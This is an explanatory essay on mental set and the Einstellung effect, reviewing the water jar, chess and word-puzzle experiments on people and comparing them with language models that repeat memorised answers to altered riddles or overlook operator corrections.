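# Mental set in people and in language models that ignore changed facts

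## What mental set is and what it would mean for a language model

Mental set is a readiness, built by earlier experience, to treat a new problem in a particular way. It usually helps, because most new problems resemble old ones. It does harm when a problem looks familiar but has changed, and psychologists have studied that harm since Abraham Luchins's water jar experiments of 1942. Language models make mistakes that look much the same. In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, and the solution is that his horse is named Sunday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes one word so that the cowboy rides out on Monday, which needs no trick to explain because Monday is one night after Sunday. A model that still replies that the horse is named Sunday has answered the old riddle. Across 30 riddles altered in this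 way, the nine models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave trick answers about half the time.

The resemblance matters most to businesses that use models. A shop that tells its chatbot about a new returns policy needs the chatbot's answers to follow that policy. If models ignore such corrections for the same reason that people overlook a shortcut, eighty years of research on people may suggest what to do about it, though the research may be misleading if the reason is different.

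### Mental set, the Einstellung effect and functional fixedness

The Einstellung effect (from the German for "attitude") is the harm a mental set does when a familiar method or answer blocks a better or correct one. Psychologists often don't clearly distinguish the two terms. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* (Ellis and Reingold, 2014) defines mental set by its negative impact, and *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* (Huang, Tang and Hu, 2018) treats the terms as synonyms.

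The separation is useful because the same readiness can help and hinder within a single task. In Ellis and Reingold's own experiment, sixty students had to make a five-letter word from a three-letter string in the middle of a screen and two of the three single letters around it. When the string was itself a word, the students took it in faster, but they needed an average of 15.3 seconds for the problems they solved, compared with 13.4 seconds when the same three letters were in a meaningless order. Ellis and Reingold's explanation is that a word is easier to hold in memory but harder to fit other letters into.

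Functional fixedness is narrower than a mental set, which concerns a person's approach to a whole problem. In functional fixedness, a person sees an object only in its usual use, as when someone who needs a shelf for a candle overlooks the box that the tacks came in.

### What a model has learned and what it reads

A language model computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, which stores patterns from that writing in the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so the model can get newer information only from its context. The context is all the text the model receives when it answers: the question, the conversation so far, and any accompanying documents or instructions.

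The business or developer that deploys a model is its operator. Operators write standing instructions, called the system prompt, which enter the context along with whatever the customer types. A system prompt may include an operator correction, a statement that something the model learned in training is no longer true. For example, a software firm might write that the latest version of its product has dropped a command that all the older manuals recommend.

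A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between the context and what the model learned in training. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created such conflicts by swapping names in passages. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

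Germany is the true answer, so although the model failed at the task of reading the passage, it is not obvious that a good assistant should believe a passage like that. An operator's correction is usually more credible, because the operator knows its own product and the training text is out of date. The altered riddle involves no dispute about facts, since both cowboys could exist. So a model might fail on the riddle out of something like habit and on the Taiwan passage out of something closer to disbelief, and the two failures would look alike from the outside.

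Some models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out extended working before they answer. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without it, so their results don't show whether the models would have noticed the changed word with more working.

### Where a set comes from

Some mental sets come from a method practised only minutes earlier. Huang and colleagues call this a short-term mental set, and they produced one by asking volunteers to remove part of a Chinese character so that another real character remained. The familiar way is to remove a radical, a component that can carry its own meaning or sound, and the unfamiliar way is to remove only a stroke. Some test characters followed a single practice item that could be solved by removing a radical, and others followed five to eight such items. For a language model, the equivalent of this practice is a prompt with several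 worked examples before the question. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) used such prompts to look for the effect in mathematics problems. The comparison is imperfect because examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, so any habit they produce disappears once they are no longer in the context.

Other sets come from skills built over years rather than from a laboratory procedure, and the person may regard them simply as competence. Reading is one such skill, which is why Ellis and Reingold could use ordinary students. Studies of experts usually use chess, as Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2007) did in *Inflexibility of experts* to test whether growing expertise makes thought more rigid or more flexible. For a model, the counterpart is training as a whole. McCoy, Yao and colleagues argue in *Embers of autoregression* that predicting the next word of internet text shapes the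 strategies models adopt, and that we can use this task to predict where they will succeed or fail. A general tendency to answer anything in riddle form with a trick would be an example of a set formed by training, even if the particular riddle had never appeared in the training text.

A set can also be a remembered answer to one question. The solver has seen the question before and recalls the answer without applying any method. The equivalent in a language model is a memorized text. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) is named after this failure, in which a model reproduces the stock solution to a famous puzzle after the puzzle has changed.

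Human evidence on remembered answers is hard to find. Fascendini and colleagues gave their riddles to 100 people as well, but excluded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle. This makes sense for studying how people reason, but it means the study compared people who hadn't learned the answer with models that in many cases had. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of what people do when they know the old riddle by heart.

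A single reply is often not enough to tell which source produced it. "The horse's name is Sunday" could come from the memorized text of the cowboy riddle or from a broad habit of looking for tricks. A model can't recall an answer it has never seen, so an obscure riddle with the same structure would help to separate the two.

### Wasted effort and wrong answers

Someone who has driven to work by the same road for years may keep taking it out of habit after a new bridge opens a faster route, which wastes ten minutes a day. But if the old road closes and the driver still turns into it, they can't get to work that way.

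Experiments on mental set use two kinds of test problem. A critical problem can be solved by the practised method or by a simpler one, so persisting with the practised method is merely inefficient. An extinction problem can be solved by a simpler method but not by the practised one, so persisting means failing to solve it.

Huang and colleagues tested similar versions of both, except that their alternative was less familiar rather than simpler. In one experiment, either removal worked on the test characters, and the volunteers had to look for both answers. After the longer practice, they found fewer of the stroke solutions and took longer to find them. In the other experiment, only removing a stroke worked. The longer practice made people slower but no less accurate, so counting right answers alone would have missed the effect.

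The questions researchers give models mostly resemble extinction problems. They come in pairs. The original item is a familiar question, and the altered item is the same question with a detail changed so that the right answer differs. The learned answer is the right answer to the original item, which the solver knows from experience or training.

Good altered items are hard to write. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) sets three conditions for altering a logic puzzle. The change should be small on the surface, the same principle should still solve the puzzle at roughly the same difficulty, and there should be exactly one solution, different from the old one. Added difficulty is then unlikely to explain a wrong answer. The cowboy riddle meets the first condition but not the second, because removing the trick changes the kind of thinking the question needs.

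The cowboy riddle is also a borderline case of error. Under their more lenient scoring, Fascendini and colleagues accepted the reply that the horse's name is Sunday and the cowboy left on the day Monday, because nothing in the question rules it out. The reply is needless rather than false, which makes the riddle more like a critical problem. Another pair in the same set gives a clearer example of error. The original describes something that lives when fed and dies when given water, and the answer is fire. In the altered version it thrives on water, so the answer is a plant, and "fire" is wrong.

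The failure also looks different in people and in models. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* recounts that many people given Luchins's extinction problem declared it insoluble. They could at least tell that something was wrong, because the practised method gave the wrong quantity of water. When a model gives a learned answer to an altered riddle, there is no such signal, because the answer reads as fluently as a correct one.

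### The persistence rate

To measure how often a solver falls back on the learned answer, one can use the persistence rate:

persistence rate = P(learned answer on the altered item, given a correct answer on the original item)

In an invented example, Model A gets 100 pairs of questions and answers 80 of the originals correctly. On the altered versions of those 80, it gives the new correct answer 52 times, the learned answer 20 times, and some other wrong answer 8 times. Its persistence rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. The 8 other wrong answers don't count as persistence, because a model that is confused by a question or bad at arithmetic hasn't stuck to the learned answer.

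The 20 pairs whose originals the model got wrong don't count either. If a model never had the right answer to the original, its reply to the altered version can't show that it persisted with that answer. Including these pairs would also make weak models look better than they are. If Model B answers only 30 originals correctly and then gives the learned answer on 15 of their altered versions, its persistence rate is 50%, twice that of Model A. Dividing by all 100 pairs would give Model B 15% and Model A 20%, which would make Model B look safer even though it has the stronger habit.

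Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, use exactly this measure for medical diagnosis and call it the "Bias Trap Rate". They give the same reason for the condition, that failure on the altered case is informative only if the model has shown that it can diagnose the typical one. Longpre and colleagues also keep only the questions that a model first answered correctly, but their "memorization ratio" divides the number of learned answers by the total of learned and new answers, leaving out all other replies. For Model A that gives 20 out of 72, about 28%. The two measures differ more when other replies are common, as they were in Longpre and colleagues' experiments. The main measure in PHANTOM RECALL is plain accuracy, which does not distinguish between kinds of error.

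The persistence rate has weaknesses. A correct answer to the original question doesn't prove that the model remembered it, since the model may have worked it out. The rate also counts only questions whose originals the model answered correctly, which can skew the comparison between models. Model B's 30 correct originals may well be the 30 most famous ones, where a model is most likely to repeat the learned answer, and then part of its high rate comes from the questions rather than the model. Comparing two models only on the originals that both got right removes most of that problem. The rate isn't useful for critical problems, where the practised method still gives a correct result and researchers need to count how many solvers used it instead of a shorter one.

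### Testing the analogy

A high persistence rate shows that a model repeats old answers, but not that it has a mental set like the one people have. For the analogy to be usable, the human and model cases should have similar causes and patterns of error, and respond similarly to remedies.

The test of cause is the most demanding of these. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* traces the effect in chess players to attention. The first idea that comes to mind directs their gaze toward information that fits it and away from information that doesn't, even while they believe they are looking for alternatives. Comparable evidence in a model would show that familiar wording makes the learned answer more likely and weakens the influence of the changed detail. It would also need to rule out explanations in which the model registers the change but sets it aside. The model might treat the changed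 word as a typing error and answer the question it takes the user to have meant, or it might treat a surprising statement in the context as unreliable.

The pattern of errors is easier to check. Most wrong answers should be the learned answer, and they should become more common as the original problem becomes more familiar. The solver should also be able to solve the altered problem when nothing familiar surrounds it, just as people who skipped Luchins's practice problems found the extinction problem easy. But matching errors can't establish the cause. Fascendini and colleagues make the related point that similar total scores can come from quite different processes.

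Whether a model responds to the same remedies as people probably matters most to its operator. If a warning that frees people from a mental set also gets the model to use the corrected fact, the operator can use that warning before anyone has worked out the mechanism. The operator has little to gain from the human research if the warning doesn't work, even if the model's errors closely match people's.

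## The water jar experiments: a habit formed in minutes

Chess players build their habits over years, but Luchins could give people a new one in minutes. *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) traces the method to unpublished experiments that the psychologists Zener and Duncker ran in Berlin between 1925 and 1930. Luchins took it much further. In *On Being Wertheimer's Student*, he recalls that his mentor, the Gestalt psychologist Max Wertheimer, would not let him publish his doctoral thesis by itself and wanted all the related experiments in one monograph. The 1942 monograph therefore contains many variations on one short test.

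### The series worked through

The test consists of arithmetic word problems. In each one, a person has three unmarked jars, A, B and C, and unlimited water, and has to measure out a target amount. In the first practice problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. As a formula, this is B − A − 2C.

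Nihei (2006), in *同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化*, a comparison of students in one Japanese science faculty over fifteen years, reprints all eleven problems:

| Problem | A | B | C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | Short method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, example | 29 | 3 | none | 20 | does not apply | A − 3B |
| 2, practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | |
| 3, practice | 14 | 163 | 25 | 99 | 99 | |
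| 4, practice | 18 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 5 | |
| 5, practice | 9 | 42 | 6 | 21 | 21 | |
| 6, practice | 20 | 59 | 4 | 31 | 31 | |
| 7, critical | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| 8, critical | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C |
| 9, extinction | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |
| 10, critical | 18 | 48 | 4 | 22 | 22 | A + C |
| 11, critical | 14 | 36 | 8 | 6 | 6 | A − C |

Problem 7 is the first that can reveal the habit. The practised formula works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does filling A and pouring off C once, since 23 − 3 = 20. In problem 9 the formula leaves 42 units, and only 28 − 3 gives the target of 25.

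The control group skipped the practice problems, so any difference between the groups on later problems should come from the practice. Luchins counted how many people used the long formula on problems 7 and 8, timed them on problem 9, and counted again on problems 10 and 11 to see whether the habit had lasted.

Some problems in the series have unintended solutions. Nihei points out that the first practice problem can also be solved with B − 9C, and problem 8 with 6C, because six fillings of the smallest jar make 18. Problem 5 can be solved with 9 + 6 + 6 = 21, which takes fewer steps than the formula. Someone who noticed this would have learned during practice that shorter methods exist, which would, if anything, weaken the habit.

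### How many people keep the long formula

Shulman reports that in one of Luchins's groups of college freshmen, 77% of the solutions to problems 7 and 8 used the long formula. Chance (1973) writes in *Increasing Resistance to the Negative Effects of Set* that people in the control group, who don't get the practice, nearly always use the short method on the critical problems and almost always solve the extinction problem, while people who get the practice typically fail the extinction problem.

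Later experiments found a less clear contrast. Nihei's students worked on a revised series that removed the loopholes and stopped before the extinction problem. In 1988, 69% of those with no practice problems used the short method on both critical problems, compared with 43% of those with two practice problems and 22% of those with four. In 2003 the figures were 43%, 6% and 3%. Practice had a large effect in both years, but in 2003 most students missed at least one short solution even without practice. The share of practised people who use the long formula therefore overstates the effect of practice unless it is compared with the share in a control group.

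### The number of practice problems

Luchins wrote that after the first practice problem, further ones made no difference to the habit, but he gave no systematic evidence for this. Crooks and McNeil tested the claim in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (2009). After excluding 16 people who had heard of the test, they gave 81 undergraduates between 0 and 40 practice problems each, then two critical problems, the extinction problem and two more critical problems. The table gives the percentage of each group that succeeded at each stage.

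| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short method on both critical problems before the extinction problem | 76 | 22 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| Solved the extinction problem | 95 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 43 |
| Short method on both critical problems after it | 95 | 89 | 73 | 60 | 38 | 29 |

One practice problem seems to have been enough to stop most people from using the short method. The exact size of that first drop is uncertain, however, because the groups were small. The percentages fit nine people in the group that had one practice problem, two of whom used the short method both times.

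On the extinction problem, by contrast, everyone who had done five or ten practice problems succeeded, and failure became common only with longer practice. People may therefore come to prefer a method almost at once, but lose some of their ability to find another when they need it only after many repetitions. Luchins was roughly right about the preference, but he was wrong about the ability to find another method.

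Crooks and McNeil also tested whether people regain flexibility after a lot of practice. On one theory, a method that has become automatic frees attention, so very practised people should notice the shortcut again. The students did get faster, from about 32 seconds on the last practice problem in the one-problem group to about 18 seconds in the forty-problem group, but they didn't become more flexible, at least within forty problems.

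### The extinction problem as an interruption

The extinction problem tests for the habit but can also weaken it, because people must find the short method to solve it, just before two more problems on which that method works. In the group with five practice problems, the share using the short method on both critical problems rose from 27% before the extinction problem to 73% after it. In the group with forty, it rose only from 7% to 29%.

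Some students did not keep using the short method after they found it. All the students given ten practice problems solved the extinction problem, but only 60% used the short method on both problems that followed.

The size of the recovery is uncertain for two reasons. Crooks and McNeil write that 44 students used the short method on both later problems, but the percentages in their table imply about 52. Both figures are well above the 24 who had done so earlier. Every group also got the extinction problem at the same point in the sequence, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing more problems of the same kind.

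### The warning "Don't be blind"

Luchins had some of the schoolchildren write "Don't be blind" on their papers after the sixth problem, just before the first critical one. More than half of them then used the short method on the remaining problems. The warning had less effect on children who misunderstood it, and some took it as only a few more words to remember.

The result is more impressive because the warning does not mention the short method. But a child who has solved five problems without trouble and then has to write down a warning can guess that the next problem is different. So the instruction may have worked partly by reminding children to pay attention and partly by hinting that there was something to find.

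Most of Luchins's other attempts to break the habit were less successful. In the abstract of a 1950 paper, reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, Abraham and Edith Luchins describe their earlier attempts as mostly ineffective. For that paper they gave people real jars and fluid, hoping that a physical task would make the short method easier to see. Shulman reports that this also had little success, and that the Luchinses blamed attitudes to arithmetic and problem solving that people brought to the experiment.

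### Time pressure

Luchins told 98 elementary school pupils that the test was timed, that their principal and teachers would review their speed and accuracy, and that it would affect their grades. During the test, the experimenters also remarked that the pupils were much slower than children in lower grades. Some of the children cried. Only two of the 98 used the short method on the critical problems, and three solved the extinction problem. Under ordinary conditions, 70% of children kept using the long formula on the critical problems and 58% failed the extinction problem, so the pressure raised both figures to nearly 100%.

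The treatment combined haste with humiliation, so the result can't show which of them caused the effect. Shulman describes two experiments from 1950 that partly separate them. Rokeach varied only the time between seeing a problem and writing a solution, and people with less time gave more rigid solutions. Harris put people under stress with insults, criticism and an unsolvable problem. The stressed group was slower than a calmer group to solve the extinction problem but no more likely to use the long formula on the critical problem. Harris's series had only one critical problem, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. Together, the results suggest that lack of time by itself makes people more rigid, and that stress mainly hurts people once the old method has failed.

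Luchins's speed test had similar results with college students, even when he told them in advance to use the direct method to avoid the children's mistakes. They still had to work out quickly what the direct method was for each problem.

### Sets in other tasks

Later researchers produced the same kind of habit without jars. In *Inducing Mental Set Constrains Procedural Flexibility and Conceptual Understanding in Mathematics* (2016), Marci DeCaro changed only the order of a set of arithmetic problems. Some, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + __, need several steps. Others, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + __, allow a shortcut. Because 7 appears on both sides, the answer is just 5 + 9. Undergraduates and schoolchildren who began with the multi-step problems used the shortcut less often than those who began with the shortcut problems.

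This design has an advantage over Luchins's. Both groups solve the same problems and do the same amount of arithmetic, so general tiredness or boredom can't easily explain the difference. The students who began with the longer problems also did worse on a later test of their understanding of the equals sign. A habit formed in one sitting may therefore affect what people learn as well as how long they take.

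Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship (1991) studied incubation, which means leaving a problem and returning to it later. They used puzzles in which a person sees three words and has to find a fourth that goes with each, as "cheese" goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Some people saw misleading words next to the puzzles, which made them solve fewer. On a second try, people did better after a break than straight away, and the break helped mainly those who had seen the misleading words. Smith and Blankenship attribute this to the misleading words fading from memory during the break, which lets other ideas come to mind.

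It is less clear whether a break would help as much with a practised formula. A misleading word seen once is easy to forget, but a procedure carried out ten times may stay in memory longer. Nobody gets stuck on the critical problems, so people may never notice that a better solution is possible, and in that case a break would not help.

In *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving*, Sergeyuk, Titov and colleagues (2023) tried to interrupt the habit by changing the surroundings. Programmers worked through two rounds of four tasks, each of which could be solved with familiar but inferior code or with less familiar, more efficient code. Between the rounds, some programmers had their code editor switched to a less familiar colour scheme. Others got the new colours and an instruction to forget the earlier tasks and solutions, and the rest got neither. Neither treatment was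 enough to overcome the mental set.

Sergeyuk and colleagues attribute this to something specific to programming. The programmers may have already had the habit from years of writing the familiar code, and new colours on the screen gave them little reason to stop. Both solutions also worked, so a programmer could keep using the familiar one without running into trouble.

### Whether keeping the formula is a mistake

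Luchins thought the habit was dangerous because "instead of the individual mastering the habit, the habit masters the individual". In 1951 Shulman questioned the evidence, arguing that someone who knows the long formula can finish a critical problem in a few seconds, and would probably need longer than that to stop and look for the short method. If so, a person who keeps using the formula is sensibly saving effort, and the experimenter has mistaken this for blindness.

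Simple arithmetic shows when the objection holds. Suppose that the long method takes L seconds and the short one S seconds, that looking for a short method takes k seconds, and that a search succeeds with probability p. Without a search the problem takes L seconds. With one, it takes k + pS + (1 − p)L on average. The search saves time only if

k < p(L − S)

Crooks and McNeil's most practised students needed about 18 seconds for the long method. If the short method took 8 seconds and one search in five found it, a search would have to take less than two seconds to save time on average.

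The same inequality explains much of what Luchins and others found. Practice makes the long method faster, which lowers L, and a run of problems without shortcuts gives people reason to think that p is low. Both make a search less worthwhile. The warning "Don't be blind" makes a search seem more worthwhile, because it suggests that there is a shortcut to find.

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect*, developed a fuller version of this argument. They reconstructed the data for Luchins's conditions from the monograph and compared them with a mathematical model of a person who wants good results but has limited time to decide. This person starts with preferences among methods and revises them only as far as the gain justifies the time. The model also assumes that people avoid physical effort, avoid costly mental work, and learn which methods have been succeeding.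 Binz and Schulz found that the model reproduced all the effects in the monograph, but failed to reproduce some of them when they removed any one of these three assumptions.

This shows that a sensible person with limited time could behave as Luchins's subjects did. It is weaker evidence that limited time explains their behavior, because Binz and Schulz were explaining results that had been known for eighty years. People's own accounts give the argument some support. In one experiment, people heard beforehand that one elaborate formula would solve all six jar problems. They worked quickly and missed the shorter solutions. They reported keeping the formula because it was fast and convenient, and because they thought the experimenter wanted them to use it.

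But compliance with the experimenter can't be the whole explanation. People in the *Mind the Trap* (2012) study were told to give the simplest and shortest solution and still showed rigidity, though those who had practised mindfulness showed less. Shulman also describes an experiment with ten rats that had learned a short path to food. He used a harness to make them take a long zigzag path about fifty times. After he removed the harness, they often kept to the long path, although they had no need to search for the short one. The rats may have learned from the harness that the short path was closed, so this is only moderate evidence against the objection.

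The extinction problem seems to be better evidence that people don't keep the formula just because it is convenient. The target is 25 units, but B − A − 2C gives 42. A person who had used the formula only for convenience should now drop it and find A − C, as people without the practice do easily. Yet 58% of Luchins's schoolchildren failed the problem under ordinary conditions, and so did 57% of Crooks and McNeil's students after forty practice problems.

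But this only partly answers the objection. Giving up also saves effort, and a child who sees little reward in one more sum may stop early. By problem 9 the formula has worked on seven problems in a row, so a person who gets 42 may reasonably suspect a slip in subtraction rather than the formula, and do the sum again. Most of Crooks and McNeil's students with five or ten practice problems passed over the short method when they didn't need it, and all of them found it when they did, which is almost exactly what the objection predicts.

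The wish to save effort doesn't easily explain how people search for another solution, because the habit directs their search even when they are making an effort. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, an article on attention deficit disorder that reviews this research, describes recordings of people thinking aloud over jar problems. They kept starting with the wrong jar even while looking for another solution. Eye-tracking suggests that people who never find the alternative keep attending to the parts of the problem that the old solution uses.

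Researchers disagree about how general this is. *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* used a different task, in which a learned sequence of steps competes with a direct one. It concluded that people could detect the direct one, and attributed their persistence with the learned sequence to how they understood the task and to an unwillingness to explore. Both findings may be right, since a direct step visible on a screen is easier to notice than a subtraction a person has to think of.

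*Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* offers a way to extend the argument about mental effort to the extinction problem. It proposes that people avoid both the effort of keeping a task's details in mind and the effort of switching to a different way of representing it. On this view, someone whose formula has just failed still has to make an effort to see the jars afresh, and may fail because the effort required is high. The extended argument covers nearly everything Luchins observed. But the high effort of seeing a familiar problem in a new way is very close to what Luchins meant by a mental set, so the argument now explains the habit and no longer shows that it is harmless.

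## Chess players and other experts: long practice that hides a better answer

Luchins's schoolchildren had learned their formula only minutes earlier, and they may have kept using it because looking for another didn't seem worth the effort. Chess players allow a stricter test because they have known their patterns for years, and an experimenter can ask them for the shortest solution and let them take as long as they like. If they still miss it, a preference for convenient answers is a weaker explanation.

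Pertti Saariluoma ran an early chess experiment on mental set in 1990. He gave twelve players four positions that all contained the same well-known checkmate, then a position where that mate still worked but two shorter ones did too. Ten of the twelve found neither of the shorter mates. But he had asked the players to find a checkmate as fast as possible, which discouraged further search, and he didn't check whether they could have found the shorter mates at all. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tried to fix both problems in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (2008).

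### One position in two versions

The familiar solution was smothered mate, which every young player learns. White sacrifices the queen to lure a black piece onto the king's escape square, then checkmates with a knight. In the position Bilalić and colleagues used, smothered mate takes five moves, and a less familiar mate takes three. This position is a critical problem like Luchins's, except that the players needed no practice beforehand. In the matching extinction problem, one black bishop stands elsewhere and guards a square the knight needs, so smothered mate fails but the three-move mate still works.

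Thirty-four strong players looked for the shortest win in the critical problem, thinking aloud with no time limit. Those who missed it then tried the extinction problem. Another 24 weaker players tried only the extinction problem, which shows how hard the three-move mate is to find when there is no familiar solution. Chess ratings, which have an average of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200 points, make the groups easy to compare. The table gives the number of players who found the three-move mate.

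| Players | Standard deviations above average | Both mates possible | Only the three-move mate possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 6 of 6 | not tested |
| International Masters | 5 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Masters | 4 | 2 of 11 | 9 of 9 |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Class A | 2 | | 5 of 8 |
| Class B | 1 | | 1 of 8 |
| Class C | 0 | | 0 of 8 |

Every Candidate Master missed the shorter mate when the familiar one was also available, and every one found it after the bishop moved. With both mates on the board, the International Masters did about as well as Class A players did with only the shorter one. The Masters did about as well as Class B players, and the Candidate Masters about as badly as average players. In each case, the familiar mate lowered the experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker, who would almost never beat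 them in a game.

Groups this small can't support such a neat figure by themselves. In the last comparison, neither group had any successes, and the result would look the same if the true drop were much larger. A second experiment makes the estimate more believable. It used more ordinary positions, 36 new experts, a five-minute limit and the more natural instruction to find the best move. On the four harder positions, International Masters and grandmasters together found the best move 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. The weaker players, who saw versions without the familiar move, scored 91%, 66% and 47%.

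All the players in the first experiment noticed smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. The grandmasters found one after a median of 7 seconds, and the players who failed stopped looking after 8 or 9 seconds, so the successful players didn't succeed by searching for longer.

Still, those searches were very short. When smothered mate was impossible, the Candidate Masters took two minutes on average to find the three-move mate, and the Masters took 44 seconds. Finding one mate seems to have made players stop long before they would normally have found the other. This resembles Shulman's objection that people with a working method sensibly save effort. The drop of three standard deviations therefore probably came partly from players stopping too early and partly from their looking in the wrong places while they searched.

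Other experts greatly underestimated this drop. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to twelve strong players and asked what percentage of players at each level would find the shorter one. The twelve guessed 86% of International Masters, 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters, but the true figures were 50%, 18% and 0%. One said, "No Master would miss [the shorter solution] in this position."

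### Where the players looked

In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) recorded the eye movements of new groups of experts, all Candidate Masters, to see where they searched. Players given the critical problem said that they had found smothered mate and were looking for something faster. Yet they kept looking mostly at the squares that smothered mate uses, and spent little time on the squares that matter only for the three-move mate. None of them found the three-move mate, while everyone given the extinction problem did. The extinction group looked about equally at the two sets of squares at first, then settled on those for the three-move mate shortly before answering.

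Stopping early is a less likely explanation here. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) reports that the five players with the critical problem took an average of 37 seconds before insisting that smothered mate was the fastest win, about as long as comparable players needed to solve the extinction problem. When the five heard that the same quick mate had been available, one refused to believe it and said it must have been a different position.

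According to *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, familiar features of the position bring a known pattern to mind. The player knows which squares matter to that pattern and looks at them. What the player sees there fits the pattern, which makes the pattern seem more clearly right, and the player gives little attention to the squares that would suggest another plan.

The eye movements fit this account but don't prove all of it. A player who can't stop thinking about smothered mate will look at its squares even if looking at them doesn't keep the thought going. The experiments changed what was on the board but didn't direct where players looked. A more direct test would draw players' eyes to the neglected squares and see whether they then find the three-move mate.

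Bilalić and his co-authors think the same mechanism causes many other errors. Their example closest to chess is radiology, where doctors who have found one abnormality on a chest X-ray often miss a second one that they would notice if it were the only one. The similarity suggests a shared cause, but researchers still disagree about why radiologists miss the second abnormality.

### When the familiar move is a blunder

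Smothered mate wins the game, so a player who finds it has no reason to be unhappy with it. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Heather Sheridan and Eyal Reingold tested what happens when the familiar move is bad. They recruited 17 experts, with an average Canadian rating of 2223, and 17 novices, who were active club players without a rating. Each player had up to three minutes per position to choose White's best move while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Four of the twelve positions were experimental, and the other eight were included to hide the experiment's purpose.

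In all four positions, the pieces in one corner looked set up for a known checkmate, but a black defender prevented it. The best move was elsewhere on the board. In one position, the familiar attacking move still helped White, but less than the best move would have. In the other three, it was a blunder that lost pieces or badly weakened White's position.

When the familiar move was good but not the best, 8 of the 17 experts and 8 of the 17 novices chose it. The other nine experts chose one of the two strongest moves. When the familiar move was a blunder, no experts chose it and most novices avoided it.

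In the first position, all the experts who avoided the familiar move found a better one, but a novice can avoid it by choosing a worse one. The identical split in that position therefore doesn't show that experts and novices are equally rigid.

Nearly everyone considered the familiar attack first. The experts looked at the corner within 0.4 seconds on average and the novices within 0.7. Across the four positions, both groups spent a little over 60% of their time looking there. Sheridan and Reingold divided each player's time on a position into quarters and found that differences appeared later. In the position where the familiar move was good but not best, the experts and novices who went on to choose it kept looking at the corner until the end, while the nine experts who found a better move gradually looked away from it. In the blunder positions, both experts and novices gradually looked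 away.

These nine experts also kept looking back at the corner, in shorter and more frequent glances. Some explained afterwards that they were working out how their new move would help the pieces there. Time spent looking at the familiar solution is therefore an imperfect sign that a player is stuck on it, so the earlier eye-movement results also call for some caution.

The interviews also suggest why some players kept searching. The nine said they had ruled out checkmate in the corner and then looked elsewhere. Of the sixteen players who chose the familiar move, two experts and four novices had not ruled out checkmate, and the rest thought the move improved White's position. Sheridan and Reingold propose that a blunder gives players feedback, because seeing that a move loses a piece is a reason to keep searching, while seeing that it brings a small advantage is not.

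The experiment supports this explanation only moderately well. It used a single position for the good-but-not-best case, so the result may partly depend on that particular arrangement of pieces. That position also always came before the three blunder positions, so players had already seen one promising attack that didn't lead to mate, and some may have become more suspicious.

Rejecting a bad move is also easier than finding the best one. Bilalić and McLeod later wrote that all seventeen experts "detected the alternative" when the familiar sequence was a mistake, but the only result that holds for all of them is that they avoided the mistake.

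Players also have to see the harm in a familiar move before they reject it. In one position from the second experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, the familiar move led by force to a lost game. Yet experts did worse on this position than on any of the others, probably because they had to calculate further ahead to see the loss. Three quarters of the International Masters and grandmasters found the better move. The paper gives 13% for the Candidate Masters, which must mean one or two people out of twelve.

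### Baseball knowledge and word puzzles

In *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, Jennifer Wiley (1997) studied knowledge that people bring from outside the task. Wiley used three-word puzzles like Smith and Blankenship's. Some began with a word that has a baseball meaning. For "plate", "broken" and "rest", the answer is "home", which a baseball fan will think of straight away because of home plate. For "plate", "broken" and "shot", the answer is "glass", but the words appeared one at a time, and "home" fit the first two.

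Twenty-four students worked on the puzzles and then took a baseball quiz, and were divided by score into a high-knowledge half and a low-knowledge half. Both halves solved 50% of the puzzles that had nothing to do with baseball. On the misleading baseball puzzles, the low-knowledge students solved 40% and the high-knowledge students solved 15%. The high-knowledge students also more often gave wrong answers related to baseball, on 31% of the misleading puzzles compared with 11% for the low-knowledge students, but with so few students this difference could be due to chance.

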